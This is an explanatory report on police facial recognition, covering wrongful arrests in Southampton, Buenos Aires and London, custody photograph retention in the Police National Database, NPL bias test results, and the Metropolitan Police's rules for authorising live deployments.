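*She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops* (Webster-Bass, 2026) reports that the lead deputy had relied on facial recognition instead of investigating fully. The state attorney's office did not put her on its Brady List, a roster of officers whose credibility as witnesses is in doubt. A spokesperson said officers generally go on the list for dishonesty or an arrest, "not for mistakes". The distinction is fair to an officer who told the truth, but it means a defence lawyer in the deputy's next facial recognition case could not learn about Nick from the list.

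## Southampton and Buenos Aires: errors in the reference database

The Florida cases depended on pictures of unknown men. Faults in the reference database, which such pictures are compared against, contributed to two more arrests, one in the south of England and one in Buenos Aires. In England, police compared pictures of two different men and decided they showed the same person. In Buenos Aires, the software matched the face correctly, but the warrant was for someone else.

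### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

In early January 2026, two police officers arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at the Southampton house where he lived with his parents. They suspected him of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a town at least 80 miles away that he had never visited. He offered evidence of his work meetings that day, but they handcuffed him and took him into custody. Police released him at two the next morning, after nearly ten hours, according to Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*.

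Thames Valley Police were investigating the burglary. They had searched the Police National Database with an image from a security camera, got Choudhury as a possible match, and asked the Hampshire force to arrest him. The officers at his door were therefore acting on another force's comparison, and Thames Valley's officers apparently did not see him in person until they came to interview him.

Choudhury says the man in the footage looked about 18 and had lighter skin, a bigger nose and no facial hair. Choudhury has a full beard. He told the BBC that officers at the station laughed at the lack of resemblance, and that those who came to interview him said they had known beforehand that he was the wrong man (Marcus White, *Mistaken arrest victim says police were laughing*). If that is accurate, the comparison was easy, and someone needed to make it properly before the arrest.

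Thames Valley Police apologised for the distress. They wrote to Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", but told reporters that it was lawful and based on the investigating officers' own visual assessment. Both explanations could be true, since the software can suggest the wrong man and an officer can then agree with it. But the experiments with "same person" labels showed that an officer who knows the software's suggestion is not judging the match independently.

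The force decided not to treat the case as a lesson for the wider organisation because it was already reviewing its use of facial recognition at a strategic level. Choudhury is claiming damages for false imprisonment and breaches of data protection law, equality law and his right to private life, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*.

Police had Choudhury's photograph on file because of a mistaken arrest in 2021, when he was a student in Portsmouth. Someone attacked him on a night out, and police arrested him, then released him without charge. He did not know they had kept the picture. His solicitor, Iain Gould, writes in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that it was well over four years old at the time of the burglary and that nobody seems to have allowed for its age. It showed Choudhury at about 21, so it may have looked more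 like the young man in the footage than Choudhury himself did by 2026.

Hampshire police took another photograph of Choudhury in January. He now worries that he will come up in more searches, and that a second arrest will look bad when he needs security clearance for government work.

South Wales Police have paid damages in a similar case. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) reports that they held a Black man for 13 hours over stalking offences after he appeared 32nd on a list of possible matches. Whoever chose him must have passed over 31 faces that the software rated as more similar. The examiner who chose Robert Williams picked the ninth face on the list.

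### How photographs enter the Police National Database

British police photograph people when they arrest them, before any decision to charge them. Each force stores these custody photographs on its own system and shares them through the Police National Database (PND). The government created the PND after an inquiry prompted by the 2002 murders of two schoolgirls in Soham recommended a national system for sharing intelligence. It went live in 2011 and draws on all 43 forces in England and Wales and those in Scotland and Northern Ireland, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the PND's search software.

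Face searching came later, with little outside scrutiny. Wilding describes how Alastair MacGregor, the first biometrics commissioner, heard in January 2014 that police were thinking of adding custody photographs to the PND, and asked them to keep him informed. Three months later he learned that they had already uploaded 12 million of them and that face searching had gone live five days earlier.

The PND holds over 19 million custody photographs, and the software can search about 16 million of them, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025). Nobody knows how many different people the photographs show, because police often hold several pictures of the same person.

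Police ran 3,360 face searches on the PND in 2014 and nearly 20,000 in 2021. After a software upgrade, they ran 85,000 in 2022, and they now run about 25,000 a month, or 300,000 a year. A photograph that has been in the database since 2014 is now compared with other faces about 90 times as often as it was then.

This matters for anyone innocent who is on file. Suppose the false match rate is one in a million. The chance that a particular person's photograph comes up wrongly in at least one of 300,000 searches is:

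1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^300,000 ≈ 0.26

That is about 26% a year, compared with 0.3% at 2014 search volumes. The real rate is not public, and it may be much lower for good probe images. The software also returns at most 50 results, which keeps some false matches off the list. But the growth in searches has raised the risk whatever the rate is.

### The 2012 ruling and the photographs police kept

In 2012 the High Court in England ruled that the Metropolitan Police had acted unlawfully by keeping photographs of two people who were arrested but never tried. One was a woman accused of assaulting a community support officer, and the other was a 12-year-old boy. The court held that keeping the photographs under the existing policy breached their right to private life. It gave the police time to change the policy and said this should take months, not years.

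The government's 2017 Custody Images Review allowed people without a conviction to ask for their photographs to be deleted, but did not make deletion automatic. A parliamentary committee examined this arrangement in a report published during the 2017–19 session. According to the review, local custody systems had no link to the courts or the Crown Prosecution Service, could not separate convicted people from unconvicted ones, and were "not generally designed to automatically weed, review or destroy images". The Home Office admitted to the committee that the system for DNA and fingerprints was "significantly more advanced".

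The difference arises because the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 strictly regulates how long police can keep DNA and fingerprints, while they can keep custody photographs indefinitely, as Gould (2026) points out in *Big Brother Can't Watch What He Can't See*. He encourages people to apply for deletion, but the right to apply is of little use to someone who, like Choudhury, doesn't know the photograph still exists.

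In 2021 the biometrics commissioner, Fraser Sampson, found that forces kept most custody photographs indefinitely, whether or not the person had a conviction, and in 2023 he told Wilding that the problem continued. William Webster, the current commissioner, has since raised the same concern. In 2024 the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, accepted that the arrangements for storing and deleting custody photographs were no longer fit for purpose and began a national programme to fix them.

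The European Court of Human Rights also faulted British practice in *Gaughran v. the United Kingdom* (2020), a case about a man in Northern Ireland whose data police meant to keep indefinitely after a minor conviction. The judgment requires better safeguards for both convicted and unconvicted people. The UK sent an updated plan for complying with it in November 2024.

The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner estimates that the PND still contains hundreds of thousands of photographs that police are keeping illegally. There is no exact count, probably because it is hard to produce one from systems that don't record case outcomes. In November 2026 His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, again found custody photographs that police should have deleted, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks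 Wrongful Arrests* (2026).

Police Scotland has stricter rules. It uploads photographs only of people charged or convicted. If a court acquits someone with no earlier conviction, the force removes the photograph from its own system and from the PND once prosecutors report the result. Under these rules, Choudhury's 2021 photograph would not have been in the PND in 2026.

Deleting such photographs protects the people in them but doesn't make the search more accurate. If the burglar was not in the database, removing Choudhury would only have moved the next most similar man up the list. The argument for deletion is mainly that someone police arrested by mistake shouldn't, in fairness, face a higher risk of arrest for years afterwards than a neighbour they never arrested.

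### Scottish photographs that the software cannot search

The Scottish review also found the opposite problem, that the PND holds photographs police are entitled to use, but its face search can't use them. Because of a software fault, many of the custody photographs Police Scotland took between 2019 and 2024 were smaller than the recommended minimum of 20 kilobytes, and extra compression reduced their quality further.

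If a culprit's only photograph is among these, the search cannot find them, and the police have no obvious way to tell from the results that the picture was on file.

The Commissioner advises extreme caution about trying to restore the photographs. A "restored" custody photograph, like a probe image sharpened by AI, could contain features the person never had, and an examiner would have no reason to doubt them because the picture came from a police station. Taking better photographs in future is safer, and the Commissioner told Police Scotland to do so before joining the Home Office's new national face matching system.

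In a rare count of results, the review also reports that 57 (1.5%) of the 3,813 face searches Police Scotland ran on the PND in 2023–24 produced a match or lead. The rate was about 2% when searches of a separate database of child abuse images were included. The Commissioner concluded that the technology was of "limited overall effectiveness", although it had helped in some serious cases.

The unusable photographs may explain part of the low success rate, but poor probe images and culprits without a record probably contribute too. The lists also seem to contain many faces that are easy to reject. In the review's example, a search for an older, bald white man could return a young Black woman with a full head of hair.

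### Error rates in the National Physical Laboratory's test

The PND's search software comes from the German company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested the version that police use and reported the test in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). NPL photographed 401 volunteers, a mix of actors, extras and police cadets. It put one custody-style photograph of each among about 180,000 real custody photographs from the Metropolitan Police, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. It then searched for the volunteers using their other pictures, including phone photographs and selfies.

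With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The pictures were sharp and had about 200 pixels between the eyes, so police can't expect the same accuracy from a shop camera.

NPL also ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the gallery. At a threshold of 0.9, none returned a false candidate. At 0.8, the results varied greatly by group:

| Group searched for | Searches that returned a false candidate |
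|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Men | 1.5% |
| Women | 3.8% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |
| Aged 12–20 | 3.3% |
| Aged 21–29 | 5.2% |
| Aged 30–41 | 2.2% |
| Aged 42–76 | 0.1% |

The rate for Asian people was 100 times the rate for White people. That ratio is imprecise, because 0.04% is fewer than two searches even out of all 3,914, but chance can't explain a gap this large. Gould gives a rate of 5.3% for Asian men, such as Choudhury.

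NPL points out that the risk of a false match falls on people in the reference database, not on the person in the probe image, and that some groups are more likely than others to end up on a candidate list. If an innocent White man and an innocent Asian man both have photographs on file, the same search system puts the Asian man at greater risk.

At the threshold of 0.9, the software found only 91.9% of the people who were in the gallery: 98% of Asian, 91% of White and 87% of Black volunteers.

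The PND's searchable gallery is nearly 90 times as large as the one in the test. If false matches rose in proportion, a 4% chance of a false candidate would become about 97%, and a 0.04% chance would become about 3.5%. The figure for Asian people is probably too high, because they made up a third of the test gallery and presumably make up a much smaller share of the PND. Some algorithms also hold false positives steady as the gallery grows. However, the test pictures were better than most real ones, so real error rates may be higher.

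### The dispute over the threshold

NPL told police chiefs about the bias in September 2024, long before the public knew of it, and the NPCC ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. Wilding and Boffey revealed in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the NPCC reversed the order a month later because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%. According to the NPCC's documents, forces objected that "a once effective tactic" now gave results "of limited benefit".

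The police had a reasonable point, because a strict threshold misses some culprits even when the pictures are good and would miss many more with blurred frames from shop cameras. But the fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many of the lost lists contained the culprit rather than only strangers.

The Scottish results suggest that most lists were useless. If 56% of Police Scotland's searches returned someone, police received about 2,100 lists. These led to 57 recorded matches or leads, or one for every 37 lists. The estimate is rough, because the 56% is a national figure and Police Scotland kept poor records of its results. If it is even close, police had to reject every face on nearly all the lists.

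The Home Office and the NPCC refused to say which threshold the PND now uses. However, the Home Office says the police setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the gallery. NPL's figure at a threshold of 0.9 was 91.9%, so the setting the Home Office describes must be lower than 0.9.

Both bodies relied on the human check to justify the lower threshold. The Home Office says that a trained user and an investigating officer must each look at any match, and that police must look for corroboration before they act. The inspectorate's 2026 findings weaken this defence. Inspectors found that some investigators didn't know a search result is intelligence, not evidence, and that others acted on possible matches without enough further enquiry. In a few cases, officers had relied too heavily on the result. Some users had also searched with pictures that were blurred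 or showed several people.

Outside regulators could not have questioned the decision at the time because nobody had told them. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The ICO's deputy commissioner called this disappointing, since the office had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

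The results came out in December 2025. The elected commissioners who oversee local forces said they knew of no one the bias had harmed, but that this was "more by luck than design". Police arrested Choudhury about a month later.

Cognitec already had a more advanced version on the market in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has since bought a different algorithm, which it says police can use at settings with no significant difference between groups. This should reduce the number of innocent people on the lists, but it won't remove anyone's old photograph from the gallery.

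### The arrest of Guillermo Ibarrola

On 24 April 2019, the city government of Buenos Aires began using live facial recognition to find fugitives. The system had 300 cameras and took its watchlist from a national register of people wanted by the courts (CONARC).

Later that year, Guillermo Ibarrola was walking out of the Retiro railway station when the system produced an alert. Police arrested him for a robbery in a city 600 kilometres away that he had never visited. They held him for six days in a small cell at the station. He slept on bare concrete and got a blanket on the second night, according to an investigation published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

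The wanted man was also called Guillermo Ibarrola. Someone had entered the innocent man's national identity number in the wanted man's record, as Biometric Update's *Problems in Argentina's justice system exacerbated by public facial recognition* explains. The error then passed through the system as follows:

1. CONARC listed the robbery suspect under the wrong identity number.
2. CONARC holds no photographs, so the city obtained them from the national civil registry, which has a picture of every holder of an identity card. The registry returned the correct photograph for the number, and so the wrong man's face went on the watchlist.
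3. The cameras filmed the innocent Ibarrola, and the software correctly matched him with his own photograph.
4. Any officer who compared the two faces would have seen the same man. His identity card would also have shown the name and number in the warrant.

Neither a better algorithm nor a more skilled examiner would have helped Ibarrola, because every comparison after the first step was correct. A lower false match rate or a second reviewer would have made the police more confident that they had the right man, which was true only in the narrow sense that he matched the reference record.

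Police could have found the mistake by checking the robbery case itself, where the suspect's age, address or description would probably have differed from Ibarrola's. They did so only when they took him to the city where the robbery had happened. According to the AI Incident Database, they then released him with a coffee and a bus ticket home.

By the time the city switched the system off in March 2020 because of the pandemic, database errors had led to 140 police checks or arrests, about three a week. Most of the people affected presumably spent much less time in custody than Ibarrola, who spent six nights in a cell. The investigators described his as an especially hard case.

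### The warrant list, the civil registry and the courts

The errors in CONARC were easy to find because the government published the register online. Human Rights Watch's *Argentina* (2020) describes typing mistakes, conflicting details, and people who appeared several times or had more than one identity number. One entry listed a three-year-old as wanted for aggravated robbery. Nobody seems to have set up even a simple check to reject suspects too young to commit the crime.

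The government updated the register every morning at seven. Frequent updates help when a court withdraws a warrant, but they can also spread a new mistake within a day. The city ran the cameras but not the register, so it depended on national authorities to correct entries.

The register also named children accused of minor offences. A United Nations expert on privacy warned Argentina in May 2019 that this violated the children's rights. More than a year later, the city was still using their data in its face searches, according to Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Buenos Aires Mayor Horacio Rodriguez Larreta re Facial Recognition System* (2020).

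Buenos Aires needed civil registry photographs only of the tens of thousands of people on the warrant list, but a court investigation found that it had made more than nine million requests for biometric data. A judge suspended the system in April 2022. The court found that the city may have used the system to collect data on journalists, politicians and human rights activists, according to The Japan Times (2024). The city denied any illegal surveillance.

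In September 2022 another judge ruled that the city had introduced the system unconstitutionally, partly because the oversight required by the city's own law did not exist. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2023. The rulings allowed the city to restart the system if it first set up proper oversight and checked the software for bias. The system was still suspended in March 2024, two years after the first order.

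Those conditions would make misuse harder, but a test for bias would not have protected Ibarrola. To prevent a case like his, the authorities would need to check that each identity number on the warrant list belongs to the person the court wants.

### Duplicate, scraped and synthetic photographs

Duplicate photographs of one person, taken at different ages and angles, give the software more chances to find a culprit but just as many chances to match an innocent person falsely. They also make deletion harder, because someone has to find every one. NPL's gallery, which came from real custody records, held 180,000 photographs of 116,000 people.

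Databases of pictures copied from the internet have weaker records than custody systems do. Clearview AI has scraped tens of billions of pictures from websites and social media. A search returns similar faces with links to the pages where they appeared, and the police must then work out who each person is. A custody photograph usually comes with fingerprints and a checked identity, while a web page may have only a caption or a username. The caption may name somebody else in the picture, and a fake account may use a stranger's photograph. Court results also do not prompt the company to delete pictures.

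These risks are plausible, but the best-known wrongful arrest from a Clearview search happened because somebody approved a match between two different people, as in Choudhury's case. In November 2022, police in Georgia arrested Randal Reid over thefts of designer handbags in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. He spent six days in jail. The Louisiana investigators had the right name for the man in the scraped picture, but he wasn't the thief.

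The law on scraped face databases varies. The EU's AI Act bans the untargeted scraping of faces to build them, while many American police departments pay for access to them. In Britain, Wilding found that police staff had used a public face search engine that MPs had called "invasive and dangerous". In August 2026 the ICO told forces to make sure images for retrospective searches come from "appropriate sources", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*.

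Most of the evidence on synthetic reference photographs concerns passport fraud, not police searches. A fraudster can blend two people's faces into one picture, called a morph, and submit it with a passport application. Software may then match either person to the same passport. British police also search the passport database, so a morph there could lead them to the wrong person of the two. Scraped databases may also contain AI-generated profile pictures, but a match with a nonexistent person would more likely waste an investigator's time than lead to an arrest.

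Police have used synthetic images as probes. Staffordshire Police told Wilding that they had searched with composite pictures, a modern form of the police sketch. An academic who helped develop the composite system said recognition rates were "very poor".

### Keeping the database accurate

Several controls could deal with these faults, and each depends on information that a comparison of two faces can't provide:

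- Checking the source. Before a photograph goes into a database or onto a watchlist, someone confirms whose it is, where it came from and why the police may hold it. For a warrant, this means comparing the identity number with the court's file. It would have protected Ibarrola, and software could do part of the work by rejecting entries with two identity numbers or an impossible age.
- Expiry dates. Each photograph gets a date on which the system removes it unless an officer records a reason to keep it. This puts the work on the police, whereas the British request system puts it on the person in the picture. An expiry date also limits how old a reference photograph can get.
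- Deletion after an acquittal or a decision not to charge. This needs a link between the custody system and the courts or prosecutors, as in Scotland. A police force that doesn't learn the outcome of a case can't act on it.
- Audit. An auditor takes a sample of records and checks them against court results and original documents. An audit of searches alone would miss a wrong identity number, because the search would look entirely proper. Police Scotland had not audited its face searches at all when the Commissioner reviewed them.
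- Passing corrections on. Whoever corrects or deletes a record makes sure that every copy changes too.

The last control is hard to apply because police copy photographs widely. In Britain, deleting a custody photograph from a local system also removes it from the PND, but deleting it from the PND leaves the local copy in place. Liberty Investigates' *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* reports that some forces also run face searches on their own separate intelligence databases. A force can't correct all the copies unless it has recorded where they went. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff* reports that the ICO's 2026 review found forces needed clearer records of where images come from and whom they share them with.

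In November 2026, the government announced new laws on police facial recognition and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Until the rules on deletion change, Choudhury has to ask for both his photographs to be removed. Hampshire police took them, so asking Thames Valley Police, whose search led to his arrest, would probably not be enough.

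## London: which rank may authorise live facial recognition, and in an emergency

Judges stopped live facial recognition in Buenos Aires partly because the oversight required by city law did not exist. In London, the Metropolitan Police (the Met) scans millions of faces a year, and its own officers approve each deployment. Britain has no Act of Parliament specifically on the technology. Police rely on their general common-law power to prevent and detect crime, and police policies set most of the detailed limits.

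Most of the rules for London are in two documents. The first is the Metropolitan Police's policy on overt use of live facial recognition, in force since 11 September 2024. Holgate and Farbey (2026) quote it at length in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis*, a High Court judgment on whether the policy is lawful. The Met expected to publish an updated version by March 2026, but in November it still described the policy on its website as under review, with the existing text in force. The second is the College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*, national guidance from the professional body for police in England and Wales. Forces should normally follow it, but it is not law.

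### From the application to the cameras

An officer who wants to use live facial recognition applies in writing, on a document called LFR Form 1. The deployment has to serve one of three purposes:

- Policing a hotspot, which is a small area with a lot of crime or one where missing people are likely to be.
- Protecting critical national infrastructure, or a public event where intelligence points to a threat to public safety. The Met has used the cameras in this way at Heathrow Airport and the Notting Hill Carnival.
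- Finding someone whom specific intelligence places at that location.

The application goes to an authorising officer, along with assessments of the likely effects on local people, equality and data protection. The College says this officer should be a superintendent or above. The ranks below superintendent are constable, sergeant, inspector and chief inspector. Under the Met's policy, the authorising officer must refuse if a less intrusive method would achieve the same aim, or if the harm to people's rights outweighs the benefit. The College wants the reasons in writing, and the date, place and duration agreed in advance.

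| Role | What this person decides |
|---|---|
| Applicant | Proposes the deployment on Form 1 |
| Authorising officer | Approves or refuses the deployment and the criteria for the watchlist |
| Gold commander | Has strategic command and keeps the deployment to the aims on the form |
| Silver commander | Runs the deployment and may suspend or end it at any time |
| Bronze commanders | Manage particular tasks, such as relations with local people |
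| Operator | Runs the system and advises on alerts |
| Engagement officer | Decides whether to approach someone after an alert |

The policy gives the Silver commander "absolute discretion" to stop, so the commander can switch the cameras off without waiting for a superintendent's permission. The College also wants one person to authorise a deployment and another to command it on the ground. In its example, however, Silver is the authorising officer and Bronze is in charge on the street, so the same title can mean different jobs in different forces.

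The watchlist for a crime hotspot depends on which offences the authorising officer considers relevant there. The Met's eleven permitted offence types range from terrorism to theft, so its watchlists are not limited to serious crime. A watchlist can include local suspects for the chosen offences, suspects for serious crimes anywhere in London, people wanted by the courts and people under certain court orders.

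The College of Policing's *Watchlist* (2022) adds that the authorising officer must approve any photograph that did not come from the police. Forces should take all reasonable steps to make sure that each photograph shows the right person, and should load the list no more than 24 hours before the deployment. The Met deletes its lists within 24 hours. A fresh list is less likely to include someone whose warrant a court has just withdrawn. But the authorising officer approves the criteria for the list and generally doesn't check every entry, so a wrong identity number like the one in Guillermo Ibarrola's case could still go unnoticed.

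### The emergency rule

The College's guidance says that a force's policy may let an officer below superintendent, but not below inspector, authorise a deployment when the matter is urgent. In practice this means an inspector or chief inspector. The guidance gives two kinds of situation that count as urgent:

- Someone's life is in immediate danger, or people or property are about to suffer serious harm.
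- Police have a brief chance to gain intelligence or advance an investigation, and the case is serious enough and the likely benefit large enough to justify acting quickly.

An authorising officer who can't respond in writing straight away may give permission orally, but must record it in writing as soon as practicable, normally before the deployment begins. In an urgent case, the written record may come afterwards.

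An officer who authorises a deployment under the urgent rule must tell a superintendent or someone more senior "as soon as practicable" that the cameras are in use and why. The superintendent then allows the deployment to continue, changes its terms or stops it. The guidance sets no limit in hours, unlike the EU's AI Act, which allows at most 24 hours to request authorisation after urgent use begins.

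This may not matter much when a superintendent is on duty and can be reached. But a deployment can last only a few hours, so it may end before a superintendent can stop it. Britain's rules on covert surveillance are stricter. Under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, a superintendent normally authorises ordinary covert surveillance by the police and an inspector may do so in an emergency, but an inspector's authorisation expires after 72 hours. The College has adopted the same ranks for live facial recognition but not the time limit.

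The investigative ground is also fairly broad because it doesn't require immediate danger. A tip that a suspected rapist will pass through a station in an hour would probably qualify, while a similar tip about a shoplifter should not. The inspector has to decide the cases in between.

Even in an emergency, police must show that the deployment is necessary and proportionate. The data protection and equality assessments can be ready in advance, because they may cover many deployments. The Met's policy allows police to skip advance notice to the public in urgent cases, but they must still put up signs at the scene.

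Immigration Enforcement, the Home Office unit that uses live facial recognition at ports, has a slower procedure. Its *IE LFR SOP* requires written approval from a Grade 7 official, a fairly senior civil servant, seven days before a deployment. This suits a planned operation at a ferry terminal better than an emergency, such as a search for someone who may be about to commit a murder.

In its guidance, the College says forces should publish a register of their deployments. It does not specifically ask them to mark the urgent ones, so the public may be unable to tell how often inspectors use this power.

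### What happens after an alert

After an alert, an operator and an engagement officer can compare the camera image with the watchlist photograph, a step that the College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022) calls "adjudication". The operator advises whether the alert is worth acting on. The engagement officer decides whether to approach the person, and should consider whether something like glare, rain or a head covering could have caused a false alert.

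Under the Met's policy, an alert must not automatically lead to a stop, but the "general expectation" is that officers will engage with the person, subject to their comparison of the images and a risk assessment. An officer who is unsure therefore has a reason to go ahead. A short conversation can settle a doubt that comparing the images can't, but if the software was wrong, an innocent person has to clear up its mistake.

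Under the policy, officers should not treat an alert alone as sufficient grounds for an arrest, search or detention. They should first make enough further enquiries to be satisfied that they have grounds. If someone does not cooperate and the officer honestly believes that an immediate arrest or detention is necessary, the officer may make those enquiries afterwards, as soon as reasonably practicable.

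The College's guidance sets no time limit for comparing the images, but in practice the officer has only until the person walks away. At a normal walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, a person covers 20 metres in about 14 seconds. Hua and colleagues gave people in their experiment only slightly less time, ten seconds, and many abandoned a correct answer because the software disagreed.

### The stop of Shaun Thompson

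On 23 February 2024, Shaun Thompson walked past the Met's cameras near London Bridge. He was a volunteer with Street Fathers, a group that tries to keep young people away from violence. The police stopped him because the software had matched him with his brother, who was wanted for breaching bail after allegedly causing Thompson grievous bodily harm.

Holgate and Farbey write that the officers doubted Thompson was the man on the watchlist, but still questioned him and made him prove his identity. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. They let him go after checking his brother's record on the Police National Computer and seeing a picture of Thompson's passport on his phone. The Met later paid him a settlement.

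A false match between brothers is easy to understand. The officers' doubts show that human review was working to some extent, but did not end the stop. Thompson had to prove that the software was wrong, when the police should have been looking for evidence that it was right. The present policy came into force seven months later. Its rule on further enquiries would help someone in his position, but only if officers don't treat a refusal to give fingerprints as a reason for suspicion.

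### Alerts, false alerts and arrests

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex studied six of the Met's early trials in an independent report published in 2019. Of the 42 alerts they analysed, the police verified only 8 (19%) as correct. Operators had judged 26 of the 42 credible enough to act on. Officers lost four of those people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, so even after human review, most of the people stopped (14) were wrongly matched.

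The technology now makes far fewer mistakes. According to the Met's annual report, the cameras scanned about 3.15 million faces in the year to September 2025 and produced 2,077 alerts. Ten were false, which is about 0.5% of alerts, or one for every 315,000 faces scanned. Officers made 962 arrests.

A stricter threshold probably accounts for much of the recent improvement in the false alert rate. The Met used a score of 0.6 until June 2024, then 0.62 for part of July, and has used 0.64 since 25 July. Holgate and Farbey report one false alert for every 33,435 faces from January to 10 September 2024, about nine times the later rate. A larger watchlist also produces more false alerts. When the National Physical Laboratory tested the system at 0.6, the false positive rate was about 1 in 60,000 with 1,000 people on the list and 1 in 6,000 with 10,000.

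There is less evidence that officers catch the remaining errors. Four of the 12 false alerts between 1 January and 10 October 2025 led to no contact with the person, so officers rejected at most a third of them before approaching anyone. Edakoth and colleagues tested untrained volunteers, who rejected about four-fifths of the hardest false matches they saw. Twelve alerts are too few for a firm comparison, and officers may approach someone because they are unsure. But the errors that remain under a strict threshold are also the ones people find hardest to spot.

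Eight of the ten false alerts in the annual report involved Black people. Ten is a small number, but chance alone is unlikely to explain this. About 13.5% of Londoners were Black at the 2021 census, and even if 40% of the people scanned had been Black, the probability of eight or more out of ten would be only about 1.2%. If a large share of the people on the watchlist were Black, that could explain some of the difference. The Met told the High Court that the National Physical Laboratory had found no statistically significant difference by race or sex at a threshold of 0.6, and the claimants did not dispute this.

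Arrests vary widely between deployments. *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (SC Media, 2026) reports 173 arrests in Croydon, south London, where the Met tested cameras fixed to lampposts and other street furniture for six months. *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* (Carter, 2026) reports that the British Transport Police, which polices the railways, scanned more than half a million faces in a London trial, with one false alert and no arrests.

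| Deployment | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met, year to September 2025 | about 3.15 million | 962 | about 3,300 |
| Met, Croydon pilot | over 470,000 | 173 | about 2,700 |
| British Transport Police trial | over 500,000 | 0 | none |

A low false alert rate therefore doesn't make a deployment worthwhile. The railway trial had a very low rate but caught nobody. The rate also doesn't show how many people on the watchlist walked past unnoticed. Forces can estimate this by putting police staff on a test watchlist and sending them through the crowd.

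### *Bridges* and the limits on discretion

The main British precedent on live facial recognition is a case that Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, brought against South Wales Police after the force used its cameras near him in Cardiff. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras.

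The watchlist could include people suspected of an offence, and that category was clear enough. But it could also include "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anyone. The force had no criteria for choosing locations. This breached the right to private life, because a policy that interferes with that right must be clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

The court accepted much of the rest. It approved of the automatic, almost immediate deletion of data about people who did not match, and called this safeguard crucial. It considered the effect on Bridges negligible, and said that scanning many other people did not give that effect more weight. Bridges's lawyers had proposed limiting watchlists to serious criminals and cameras to places such as airports and large events. The court did not require either limit.

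Police could therefore meet the court's objections by writing better policies, without a new Act of Parliament or a judge's permission for each deployment. The College's guidance followed in 2022.

### The 2026 challenge to the Met's policy

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, argued that the Met's policy still had the fault the court found in *Bridges*. Computer Weekly's *Metropolitan Police needs effective constraints on live facial recognition use, court hears* reports their claim that virtually nothing in the policy limited where the Met could place the cameras.

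The argument was largely about how to define a crime hotspot. The Met divides London into hexagons 400 metres from corner to corner and scores each one by the number of crimes, the harm they caused and the number of days on which they happened. A hexagon is a hotspot if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime is rising there, is in the top quarter for the local command area, so even the safest command area has hotspots.

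Some rough arithmetic shows why the claimants were concerned. If a high crime rate and a fast-rising one were unrelated, the share of hexagons that met at least one test would be:

1 − (0.75 × 0.75) ≈ 44%

The police may also put cameras on access routes within about 300 metres of a hotspot. One hexagon covers about 0.1 square kilometres, or about 0.75 with a 300-metre margin around it. Hotspots cluster, so these margins overlap, and not every street in them is an access route. Still, the policy could plausibly allow cameras in most of the busy places in a district.

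Holgate and Farbey dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. In their view, a broad power can be lawful, and the question was whether the rules prevented officers from deciding on a whim. The policy defined the permitted purposes, people and places, and they described its chain of command as "a far cry from the whim, caprice, malice or predilection" of one officer.

Thompson and Carlo did not argue that the Met's use of the cameras was disproportionate, so the court didn't decide whether scanning millions of people to make about a thousand arrests a year is justified. Local Government Lawyer's *Met Police to roll out permanent static facial recognition cameras* reports that an appeal is planned, so the ruling may not be final.

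### Should police authorise themselves?

The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, has argued that policing "will fail if it is not allowed to keep pace with criminals", in Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). The practical case is that officers can spend days looking for one wanted person, while a camera may find several in an afternoon. One arrest in Croydon led to a two-year prison sentence for a registered sex offender. Police Professional's *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* reports that 85% of Londoners support using the technology to keep them safe.

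Money is another reason. When the Met announced in 2025 that it would lose 1,400 officers and 300 staff, it also planned to increase live deployments from four a week to as many as ten, according to Computer Weekly's *Met Police to double facial recognition use amid budget cuts*. But London Assembly member Zoë Garbett points out in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026) that the Met has not disclosed the full cost of deployments. Without that figure, nobody outside the force can tell whether the same officers would have caught more people by other means.

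Critics also object to who makes the decisions. The applicant, the authorising officer, the commanders and the superintendent who reviews an urgent authorisation all work for the police. The board that oversees the technology reports to the Met's management. Privacy International's *Live facial recognition APP consultation* (2021) described the College's draft guidance as an apparent attempt to bypass Parliament.

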